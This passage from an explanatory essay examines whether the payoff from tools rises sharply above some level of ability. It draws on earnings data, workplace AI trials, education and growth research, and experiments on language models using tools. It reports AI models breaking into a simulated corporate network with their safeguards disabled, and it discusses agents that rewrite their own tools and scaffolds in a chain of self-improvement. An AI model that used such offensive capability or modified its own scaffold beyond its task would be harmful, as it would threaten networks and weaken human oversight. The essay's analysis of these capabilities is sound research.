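| €80,000 | 200 | 450 | 31% |
| €300,000 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The men with the highest incomes are less able on average than those in good jobs. Still, the high-ability group earns more on average (€42,700) than the moderate-ability group (€35,200). Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a more general model by Denrell and Liu (2012), in which early successes make later ones more likely. Because moderately skilled people are far more numerous than highly skilled people, the lucky ones among them can outnumber the highly skilled at the very top.

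When researchers group Swedish men by ability instead, the plateau seems to disappear. The review *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* cites an analysis by Lindqvist and colleagues in which earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers and more slowly, at similar rates, in the other groups.

Finnish data show no plateau, whether men are grouped by ability or by earnings. In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) found that men's earnings rank rose almost in a straight line between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, and slightly faster above that. Men in the top 1% of earnings had an average test score at the 80th percentile, 12 percentiles higher than men at the 90th percentile of earnings, who in turn scored only 8 percentiles higher than men at the 80th. The steepening is probably real, because the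 data understate the highest wages, which should have made the curve look flatter at the top. A later paper by Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), used data on more than 350,000 men from each country and found much the same pattern in Norway.

Nobody has explained why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that high earners there may take more of their income as capital gains, or that some future high earners made little effort on the test, but has no firm evidence for either.

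### How a straight line can hide thresholds

These studies count against a single level of ability at which the payoff suddenly rises or stops rising for everybody. They are much weaker evidence about any one task, because a grade average or a salary combines many tasks, and many small steps at different levels of capability can add up to a line, as the earlier example with a hundred steps showed.

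Errors in the test blur the steps further. Suppose a task requires an ability of at least 110 on the IQ scale. Even on a good test, with a reliability of 0.9, some people who score 105 are really above 110 and some who score 115 are really below it.

| Test score | Chance of being able to do the task |
|---|---|
| 105 | 11% |
| 110 | 41% |
| 115 | 78% |
| 120 | 96% |

A perfectly sharp threshold therefore looks like a slope 15 points wide, and averaging over a few other tasks would straighten it.

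People also avoid work they would fail at. Someone who cannot follow university physics usually studies something else and may get good grades in it, so the data contain few of the failures that would reveal the threshold. Employers' screening of applicants has the same effect. This is one reason ability predicts performance only modestly within jobs. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability*, found an average correlation of 0.16 across 153 samples with 40,740 workers, before correcting for errors in the ratings. At that correlation, a worker who scores one standard deviation higher performs about a sixth of a standard deviation better.

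The curve can be far from straight when an outcome is rare and demands a lot of ability. Terviö cites Finnish research by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual puzzle test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. The share rose steadily with the score, so the pattern is closer to the convex curve than to a threshold.

### Workers with AI assistance

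Trials of AI assistance study something closer to single tasks, and they change the tool while the workers stay the same. They measure B(c), the tool's benefit to workers of different ability, more directly than any study of careers can. But most of these trials define "weaker" workers by their lower past performance, which reflects experience and effort as well as intelligence.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read customers' messages and suggested replies, having learned largely from the company's best agents. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled improved by roughly a third, while the most skilled became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work. New agents with the assistant performed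 as well after two months as others did after more than six. The tool thus substituted for skill. The company did not assign the assistant at random, but the staged introduction let the researchers compare agents who had it with similar agents who did not have it yet.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave a random half of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4-based adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. But compared with similar owners without the adviser, those whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to have come from which suggestions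 they chose and how they carried them out.

Advice can harm people who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones. Suppose an adviser makes three suggestions and the owner follows one. One suggestion would earn the owner 100, and each of the other two would lose 100. An owner who picks at random loses 33 on average, while one who picks the good suggestion 60% of the time gains 20 on average. The break-even ability is the level at which an owner chooses correctly half the time. Owners below that level would do better to ignore the adviser, but they may not know they are below it. A threshold calculation therefore leaves out some losses if it assumes that people use only the tools that benefit them.

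AI can improve workers' performance on one task and worsen it on another. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43% and the others by 17%. The researchers also designed a business problem that looked similar but that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, because the answer depended on interview details that seemed to conflict with a spreadsheet. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. The consultants were highly educated, so general ability did not protect them from a confident wrong answer.

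In a trial reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what might be wrong in short descriptions of illness. Language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users left out important symptoms or failed to recognise the right suggestion when they got it.

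Trials of AI assistants for programmers have found both gains and losses in speed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with access to an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. In a smaller trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced programmers working on large projects they already knew well took 19% longer on tasks where they were allowed to use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer models, but the results were hard to interpret because many programmers did not want to work without AI. METR thought that AI had probably begun to speed them up.

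(A much-cited 2024 paper had reported that AI nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a materials laboratory and did little for the weakest. MIT, where its author was a student, said in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.)

Most of these differences seem to come from the kind of skill the user still has to supply. In customer support, the assistant provided what new agents lacked, and agents could usually tell whether a suggested reply fitted the customer's question. The Kenyan owners had to judge advice about their own businesses, and the results appeared only weeks later. The consultants and the patients needed to notice when something was wrong or missing, and the experienced programmers already knew most of what the assistant could tell them. This fits the earlier distinction between tools that replace the skill to carry out a task and tools that multiply judgment.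 But it is an explanation after the fact, because none of these trials varied the need for judgment while keeping everything else the same.

The trials also provide little evidence of how sharp any threshold is. Most compare two or five groups of workers, and a gain of 15% in one half and a loss of 8% in the other could come from a gradual change or a sudden jump. The break-even point has probably moved too, since the customer-support assistant used a version of GPT-3 and most of the other trials used models from 2023 to early 2025. Users need less judgment on a given task when the model makes fewer mistakes, though they may then give it harder tasks.

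### Schooling and the spread of technology

For most countries, the largest stock of tools is the technology that other countries already use. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that education helps people adopt it. In their example, a farmer with more schooling can read about a new seed and judge whether it is worth the risk, while farmers with less schooling wait until they have seen it succeed on a neighbour's land.

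Researchers in this area usually measure education by the average number of years that adults spent at school. Schooling here represents acquired skills such as reading and arithmetic, which determine what people can do with a new technology. It doesn't measure intelligence, because it depends on how many schools a country builds and whether families can afford to do without their children's work, so a population with two years of schooling may be just as intelligent as one with twelve.

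In Nelson and Phelps's model, A is the level of technology a country uses and T* is the best level available, which grows at a steady rate λ. The country's technology grows at the rate

Φ(h) × (T* − A)/A

where h is schooling and Φ(h) is the speed of adoption, which rises with h. A country that is further behind has more to adopt and so grows faster. In the long run, every country with some schooling grows at the rate λ and stays behind by a constant proportion. If λ is 2% a year and adoption speed is 1% for each year of schooling, a country with two years of schooling settles at half the best available level and one with eight years at 80%. There is no threshold, because even a little schooling is enough to keep up with the leader's growth.

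Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, changed one assumption. In their preferred version, being very far behind makes adoption harder, perhaps because a country with few engineers and little electricity cannot use the newest machines. Growth in a follower's technology is then

g × h + c × h × (1 − A/A*)

where A* is the leader's level, g measures how much schooling helps a country to invent things itself, and c measures how much it helps the country to adopt things from the leader. The last bracket can never exceed 1, so a follower's growth can never exceed (g + c) × h. If that is less than the leader's growth, the follower falls further behind for ever.

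If g is 0.2% and c is 0.6% for each year of schooling, a leader with ten years of schooling grows at 2%. The critical level is then 2 divided by 0.8, or 2.5 years.

| Average years of schooling | Fastest possible growth | Long-run technology, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | falls towards 0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 22% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 67% |

This is the same flat-then-steep curve, but its effects take a long time to appear. A country with two years of schooling that started far behind the leader would lose only about 13% of its relative position in 35 years.

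Benhabib and Spiegel fitted an equation that contained both versions to data on productivity growth in 84 countries between 1960 and 1995. The version with a critical level fitted better. They put that level at about 1.8 years of schooling in 1960, when 27 countries were below it. Of these, 22 had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years. By their estimate, only four countries remained below the critical level in 1995.

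The researchers estimated the critical level from the same 35 years of growth, so the 22 out of 27 result was not a forecast. Many of the 27 countries were also newly independent African states that went through wars, coups or falling export prices, any of which would have slowed growth whatever their level of schooling.

Foreign companies bring technology with them, so their investments offer another test. Borensztein, De Gregorio and Lee (1998), in *How Does Foreign Direct Investment Affect Economic Growth?*, studied investment from rich countries in 69 developing countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Foreign investment went with faster growth only where men averaged more than about half a year of secondary schooling. Above that level, it seemed to add more to growth than the same amount of domestic investment. The researchers assumed that the benefit of foreign investment rises in a straight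 line with schooling, so half a year is the point where the estimated benefit becomes positive, not evidence of a sudden change.

It is uncertain whether schooling caused any of this. Families may keep their children at school because they expect the economy to grow and reward education. Good government could also raise both schooling and growth. *Does Schooling Cause Growth?* (Bils and Klenow, 2000) estimated that the effect of schooling on growth explains less than a third of the link between the two. *Does Foreign Direct Investment Accelerate Economic Growth?* (Carkovic and Levine, 2005) used methods meant to allow for such problems and found no reliable effect of foreign investment on growth, even in countries with more schooling.

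Years at school are also a poor measure of what people learn. Hanushek and Woessmann (2012), in *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, found that countries whose pupils did better on international tests in mathematics and science grew faster. Once they accounted for test scores, years of schooling explained almost none of the remaining differences in growth. A critical level stated in years may therefore represent a different amount of learning in each country.

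The best support for Nelson and Phelps comes from comparing districts within India. In the late 1960s, farmers there began planting new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, which needed the right amounts of water and fertiliser. Some districts suited the new seeds much better than others. Foster and Rosenzweig (1996), in *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments*, found that primary schooling became more valuable to farmers where the new seeds raised yields most, and that families in those areas then sent more of their children to school.

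## What experiments show about AI systems and tools

Researchers can isolate the effect of ability better with AI systems than with people, because nobody can give the same farmer both two and ten years of schooling and compare the harvests. They can run one model on the same tasks with and without a tool, then repeat the comparison with weaker and stronger models, which measures the tool's benefit, B(c), directly. The main difficulty is that models of different sizes usually differ in training too. Most of these experiments also include only four or five models, too few to show how narrow a threshold is.

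### Model size or training

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught language models to call tools, such as a calculator, by writing a short command in the middle of a sentence. A model first inserted possible commands into ordinary web text. The researchers ran the commands, kept those whose results made the next words easier to predict, and trained the model on the edited text. They did this with GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), and with four smaller models.

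The two smallest models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, gained almost nothing from most tools. Tools began to help at about 775 million parameters and still helped a great deal at 6.7 billion. With a calculator, the trained GPT-J solved 40.4% of one set of arithmetic word problems. It solved 14.8% when the researchers blocked its tools, and GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large, solved 14.0% without tools.

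Searching Wikipedia was an exception, which helped even the small models. Schick and colleagues suggest that the search tool was easier to use. The models may also have had more practice with it, because examples of searches outnumbered examples of calculations by more than 50 to one in the training text made with GPT-J. Practice can't be the whole explanation, because the text also contained many examples of a question-answering tool that did not help the small models.

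Even GPT-J rarely searched unless the researchers intervened. On one set of questions, it used search on only 8.5% of them and scored 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% it scored without tools. The researchers then made it call a tool whenever a call was among its ten most likely next words. It used search on every question and scored 26.3%. Its ability was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how readily it used the tool.

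*VectraYX-Nano* (Santillana, 2026) describes a much smaller model, with 42 million parameters, that answers questions about computer security in Spanish and can look things up in databases. It first scored zero on a test of choosing the right tool, as one might expect of a model far below 775 million parameters. But only about one in 200 examples in its final stage of training showed a tool in use. When Santillana raised the share to about one in 20, the score rose to 0.23 out of 1, averaged over four training runs, so the apparent size threshold had come from the training data. Santillana's explanation is that the model tended strongly to start an ordinary answer, and a few examples were not enough to make it start with a command instead.

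A score of 0.23 is still low. If the test covered the six groups of tools evenly, a model that called one at random would pick the right group about one time in six. Model size still mattered. When Santillana used a training method that needed fewer resources, with the same share of examples, the 42-million-parameter model scored 0.15 and a 260-million-parameter model scored 0.45, although the larger model's score varied widely between runs. When Santillana doubled the amount of text in the first, general stage of training, the small model did slightly better on another test, but its tool score fell back to zero with every training recipe except one.

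The two studies measured different things, since a model can choose the right tool and still not benefit from it. Even so, a score of zero is weak evidence that a model is too small unless researchers have also varied its training. Schick and colleagues did not vary the share of tool examples, so we cannot tell from their result whether the smallest models lacked ability or practice.

### Ready-made tools for tracing failures

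Large websites consist of many small programs that depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause errors in others. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four of Alibaba's Qwen models could trace such errors to the faulty program. The test contained 375 deliberately caused failures in two online shops, with 12 and 15 programs, and a train-booking site with 64.

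In one version of the test, the models had only Python, a general programming language, and had to write their own analysis. In the others, they had ready-made tools instead of Python. Retrieval tools fetched measurements such as processor load, analysis tools searched the measurements for unusual patterns, and diagnostic tools ranked the programs most likely to have caused the failure. The table gives the percentage of failures that each model traced to the right program.

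| Model | Python only | Retrieval | Retrieval and analysis | Retrieval, analysis and diagnosis | Runs that used a diagnostic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.8 | 29.3 | 59.6 | 45.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.6 | 45.2 | 49.9 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.6 | 45.0 | 63.9 | 69.2 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.4 | 52.7 | 64.0 | 78.0 | 94.0 |

The best and worst models were 71 percentage points apart with only Python, but 14 points apart with ready-made retrieval and analysis tools. Compared with Python, these tools therefore substituted for ability. All three weaker models did better with them, while the strongest did worse.

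The strongest model did worse partly because it had lost Python. Luo and colleagues never gave a model both Python and the ready-made tools, so we don't know whether the extra tools would have harmed a model that could still write its own analysis. The result also depends on whether payoff includes speed and cost as well as accuracy. With diagnostic tools alone, Qwen3.7-Plus traced 82.8% of failures, almost as many as with Python, in 36 seconds instead of 89 and for less than half the cost. A company that loses money every second its website is down might well prefer the diagnostic tools.

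The diagnostic tools were complements to ability. Adding them to the other two kinds lowered the smallest model's score by 13.9 points and raised the others' by 4.1, 5.3 and 14.0. On this test, the tools' break-even ability lies between those of the two smallest models. But the smallest model almost never called them, and Santillana's experiment suggests that training can change such a habit in a model of any size.

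The models also had to name the type of fault, such as a full memory or a slow connection. With retrieval tools alone, all four were right about 24% of the time, close to the 20% they would get by guessing. Adding analysis tools raised this by 4.3, 4.9, 15.0 and 23.0 percentage points, from the smallest model to the strongest. The smallest model, which gained least here, had gained most from the same tools in locating faults. This may be because a list of unusual measurements narrows the search for any model, but naming the fault requires interpretation, since several faults can produce the same symptoms.

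The jump in the Python column from about 40% to 85% may not reflect a threshold, because no model in the test scored in between and Qwen3.7-Plus is from a later generation with different training. The scores would look the same if success rose steadily with ability and the strongest model were far ahead of the others.

### Three conditions for a tool to help

Luo and colleagues examined the records of each run to explain why the same tools helped some models more than others. They concluded that a model benefits from a tool only if it delegates work to the tool, calls it properly and keeps correct results.

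A model gets the tool's full benefit only when it meets all three conditions, so their probabilities multiply, as with the steps of a long task. A model that meets each condition half the time, independently, gets the full benefit in one run out of eight. At 90% each, it gets the full benefit in 73% of runs. The gain from a tool can therefore rise steeply even if the model improves only gradually at each condition.

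The four models failed at different points. Qwen3-8B did not delegate to a diagnostic tool that would have ranked all the programs, and usually inspected them one by one. Having the diagnostic tools available still lowered its score, because the longer list of tools disrupted its search. Its runs became longer and included more incorrectly written commands. A tool can therefore harm even an agent that never uses it, and the break-even calculation leaves out this loss.

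Qwen3-235B delegated but often called the tools badly. In about a third of its calls to one diagnostic tool, it set the tool to examine too short a period, and the tool's first suggestion was right in 53% of cases, down from 83%. Qwen3-32B got suggestions as good as the strongest model's but rejected nearly a third of the correct ones.

Even Qwen3.7-Plus would have done better if it had accepted the tools' suggestions more often. With only diagnostic tools, it rejected a correct suggestion in 4.2% of runs and replaced a wrong one with the right answer in only 2.7%. When it also had analysis tools, the figures were 9.3% and 3.8%. The analysis tools often pointed to a different program from the diagnostic tools, and the model sometimes switched to it. These switches were right 79% of the time in one of the shops, but only 5% of the time in the other two systems. The model had no advance information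 about which kind of system it was in, so the same tendency to switch helped in one system and hurt in the others.

These findings come from one family of models and from failures that researchers deliberately caused, but the three conditions should apply more widely because they describe what anyone using a tool has to do. The members of the public who consulted a language model about an illness often failed to call the tool properly, by leaving out symptoms, or failed to keep its result, by overlooking the right suggestion.

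### Tools written by people and by other models

Unlike the Qwen experiment, *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied who wrote the tools. It tested five models on WebArena, a set of tasks on imitation websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. The models could click and type like a person, and when given tools, they could also run ready-made commands, such as one that searches the shop.

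People wrote one set of commands, GPT-5-mini wrote another, and GPT-4o, an older model, wrote a third. The table shows how many percentage points each set added to the models' success rates. The models are ordered from weakest to strongest by their success rates without tools in the experiment with human-written commands.

| Model | Written by people | Written by GPT-5-mini | Written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
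| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

The human-written commands helped every model, and they helped those of middling ability most. The gain rose from 12.4 points for the weakest model to 19.6 for GPT-5-mini, then fell to 13.4 for the strongest. A second set of tasks, which relied more on images, produced smaller gains that also peaked at GPT-5-mini. The commands thus seem to complement ability in weaker models and substitute for it in stronger ones. However, the gains differed by only a few points, and the pattern is based on only five models.

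The large gains from human-written commands are also partly due to a low starting point. Each set of commands came with its own program for controlling the browser, and the one used with the human-written set gave the models only text, without pictures of the page. In that set-up, GPT-5 succeeded at 36.5% of tasks without tools and 49.9% with them. In the set-up used with GPT-5-mini's commands, GPT-5 succeeded at 52.9% without tools. All five models did better without tools in the second set-up than with tools in the first.

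Commands written by a model reliably helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 each write commands for two of the websites, then gave the commands to three models. GPT-5-nano, the weakest, gained in every case. GPT-5-mini gained on both sites only with GPT-5's commands. GPT-5 gained about one point with its own commands and lost up to 9.7 points with GPT-4o's.

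This is clear evidence of substitution. A command written by a stronger model lets a weaker one carry out a procedure it could not have worked out itself, but is of little use to a model that could have written a better command. When the author is better, its tools are useful to more capable models. Lou and colleagues point out that earlier teams disagreed about whether weak or strong models gain more from tools. Those teams had tested only a few models with tools from a single source, but the answer depends on how each model compares with the tools' author.

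The form of a tool also mattered. Lou and colleagues turned GPT-4o's commands into instructions that a model could read and follow. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the commands or no help, while GPT-5-nano did better with the commands, which it could simply run. GPT-5 could follow the useful parts of the instructions and ignore the rest, but it had to run a command as a whole. The same knowledge thus became a complement to ability when a model had to interpret it. With only two models, the experiment can't show whether the advantage shifts from commands to instructions gradually or suddenly as ability rises.

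Commands also took effort to use. The human-written set averaged 437 commands per website, so models had to read much more text to find the right one. They also took more steps per task than they did without tools. GPT-5-mini wrote only about eight commands per site, and models that used those finished in fewer steps. GPT-4o's set contained many long commands for very specific jobs, a large share of which no model ever used. The human-written commands were mostly short and easy to combine, and models used two or more of them in about half the tasks.

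### When a model lacks one particular skill

A tool can help one model a great deal and leave others of similar ability almost unchanged. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, had models operate Android phones by typing commands instead of tapping the screen. They then added four simple tools for searching a database and for reading, writing and finding files. The models could already do all of this with longer commands.

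On 116 kinds of task, the tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex by 11.8 points in one set-up, from 49.7% to 61.5%, and by 14.3 points in another. They also cut its running costs by about a quarter. No other model's success rate changed by more than 1.4 points. Gu and colleagues conclude that tools help weaker models, because Codex had the lowest score without them.

General weakness does not explain the result very well. Without the tools, another model, MiniMax M2.7, scored only slightly higher than Codex. With them, it gained 1.1 points in the first set-up and nothing in the second, and Codex overtook it in both. If a single level of ability determined the benefit, two models with such similar scores should have gained similar amounts, and neither should have overtaken the other.

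Gu and colleagues found a more specific cause in the records. Phone commands often contain quotation marks and other special characters, which a model has to mark so that the phone doesn't misread them. Codex often got this wrong, and the tools did it automatically. The tools seem to have made up for one narrow skill that Codex lacked and the others mostly had. Among the runs that still failed with the tools, fewer ended because Codex gave up too early, but more ended because it acted against its own reasoning or did not check its work properly.

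A tool's benefit may therefore appear to have a threshold in overall ability when it depends on whether each model has a particular skill. If most strong models have the skill and most weak ones lack it, a chart of the benefit against overall ability will show a sharp drop somewhere in between. A model with unusual strengths and weaknesses will not fit the pattern.

How a model controlled the phone made a larger difference than the four tools did. Gu and colleagues wrote 45 kinds of task that are awkward on a touchscreen, such as deleting every file of a certain type or finding out whether anyone sent a text message during yesterday's meetings. Models that typed commands completed 61% to 69% of them, and models that used the screen completed 22% to 33%. On tasks that combined information from several apps, no model that used the screen completed more than about 11%. But the researchers tested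 the two methods with different models, and the ones that typed commands were generally more powerful, which may explain some of the gap.

### Tools that make little difference

Models sometimes call tools that they don't need. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two models that answer questions about images and can write code to enlarge part of a picture or do a calculation. One model, asked to name the material of a glove in a photograph of street food, wrote a program that only reloaded the photograph, and then answered. A model without tools got the answer right at the first attempt.

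To find out how often tools mattered, the researchers told each model to answer without writing code. They also trained a separate model on similar questions without tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of these tool-free versions. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%.

These percentages somewhat understate the value of tools, because the tool-free side had two chances to solve each problem. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also tested each model with and without its tools on the questions where it had called one. Tools turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.3% of DeepEyesV2's cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.4%. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. On average, then, the tools had almost no effect on accuracy, but the results varied by test. DeepEyesV2 scored 41.5% with tools and 33.1% without on one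 test of everyday images, but it did worse with tools on a test of reading text in pictures.

The two models have similar ability, so the study can't show whether the benefit changes with ability or has a threshold. It does show that the number of tool calls is a poor measure of how much the tools help. A model that had learned only to call tools would look skilled at using them unless someone also tested it without them.

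Research on skill libraries has found the same problem. A skill library is a collection of procedures, such as short programs or written instructions, that an agent saves and looks up later. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers, most of them about such libraries, and reports that an agent may use its saved skills often without benefiting much from them. Finding the right skill can also become harder as the library grows, and some libraries stop being useful if nobody repairs or removes old entries.

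Expanding a skill library can therefore make it less useful to a weak agent and more useful to a strong one. Suppose a library of 50 skills covers 40% of an agent's tasks, and one of 500 covers 70%. A weak agent that finds the right skill 90% of the time in the small library and 45% in the large one gets help with 36% of its tasks from the small library and about 32% from the large one. For a strong agent that finds the right skill 95% and 80% of the time, respectively, the share rises from 38% to 56%.

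Li also lists gains for weaker models as a recurring pattern, which agrees with Lou and colleagues' results for commands written by stronger models. The papers are hard to compare, however, because the models, tools and scoring methods usually differ all at once. The review supports substitution in some cases but doesn't locate a threshold. (Many of these agents write their own skills, and some even rewrite the program that runs them, which changes the tool stock as they work.)

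### An abrupt change between generations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much sharper result in December 2026. Its test kept the environment the same and changed the models, so it concerns the return to capability rather than the benefit of one tool. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, for models to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

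Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut off a twelfth. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

Several conditions favoured the models. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that no human team defended the network and that the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop models from helping with attacks. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, but no login details. Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. In Infosecurity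 Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre says that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, but that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or avoid a capable security team.

Part of the apparent threshold between no successes and nothing but successes comes from the scoring, which counts only complete break-ins. In AISI's tests on an earlier network, the attack had 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of them on average and Claude Mythos Preview 22, but only Mythos Preview ever finished, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The improvement is moderate when measured by average steps, but looks like a new ability when only finished attacks are counted. AISI afterwards reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10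 attempts. If every step were equally hard and errors were independent, going from 3 to 6 in 10 would require accuracy per step to rise only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

Other tests suggest that the newer models were much better but still failed often. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges that involve real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

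A steady fall in the error rate does not easily explain both sets of results. Under the formula for long tasks, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires about 22 times fewer errors per step. The improvements Irregular measured would require only 1.6 to 4.3 times fewer. Luck could explain some of the difference. If each model had a dozen attempts, the true success rates might have been 22% and 78%, which would require about six times fewer errors. The two organisations also set different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

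Alternatively, the older model may have been unable to do some necessary part of the attack at all. The institute saw both Astra models carry out original security research, which it had not seen models do before. If entering the network required that ability, a model without it would fail however reliably it did everything else, while a model with it could succeed nearly every time.

Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence of a threshold in payoff. It is also evidence of a fast rise in capability, and the two are hard to separate because no model between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra took the test. The threshold could be narrow, or the newer models could have crossed a wide one in a single step. The payoff kept improving after the success rate reached its maximum, as the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

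The institute plans to repeat the test with better isolation between parts of the network, starting some attacks inside the network and others outside. An attack from outside has more stages, so if the threshold is real, a model should need more ability to succeed. A model that always succeeds from inside and always fails from outside would show that the accidental head start had moved the threshold.

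## When agents improve their own tools

In the experiments above, the tools mostly stayed the same while a model used them. But AI systems now write software, so they can improve the tools they will use next, and a better tool may help them build a still better one. This chain of improvements can die out or keep going, depending on how much each improvement adds to the next.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses nuclear fission to explain the difference. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads to less than one new neutron on average, but keeps growing if the average is more than one. Adding a little uranium moves the average smoothly from just below one to just above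 it, without changing the neutrons themselves.

### The critical point

Suppose each improvement to a set of tools leads to k further improvements of the same size. The first leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total adds up to 1/(1 − k) times the first improvement. Once k reaches the critical point of 1, the total has no limit.

| k | Total after 10 further rounds | Total after 100 further rounds | Final total |
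|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 63.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 152,000 | no limit |

The final total rises steeply as k approaches 1, from 10 at 0.9 to 100 at 0.99. It is hard to tell from the early rounds which side of the critical point a process is on. After ten rounds, the totals for 0.99, 1 and 1.01 are within about 10% of each other, although only the first will level off.

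The critical point differs from break-even ability, the capability at which a given tool becomes worth using. An accountant who saves an hour a day with a spreadsheet program is far above break-even, but if none of the saved time goes into writing better spreadsheet programs, k is zero. An agent can also be above the critical point when each improvement is tiny, as long as each leads to at least one more. Break-even ability concerns one agent and one tool at one moment, while k describes how agents' use of the tool stock, T, makes it grow. If k rises with capability, a small gain in capability near the critical point greatly increases the eventual benefit.

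k can change from one round to the next. If agents make the easiest improvements first, it falls. For example, if k starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.1 each round, the process begins above the critical point, but the gains start to shrink after a few rounds. They add up to about eight times the first improvement.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove a simple version of this for AI agents that revise their own code. If quality has a fixed maximum, the total gain cannot exceed the distance to that maximum, so the gains must shrink towards zero. They can continue only if the agent keeps extending the set of changes it can make. It might do this without retraining, by rewriting its scaffold, the software around a model, including its instructions, tools and tests. For example, an agent that writes a new testing program can then make repairs it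 could not check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that an unchanged model still sets a limit, however good its scaffold becomes.

They also found that a coding agent's gains on a public benchmark shrank with each round of revision. In 401 real development sessions, the amount of code changed also fell steadily. But it fell in sessions from before programmers had AI tools too, so we can't tell from the decline whether AI agents had run out of changes they could make.

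### Hanson's toolmaking company

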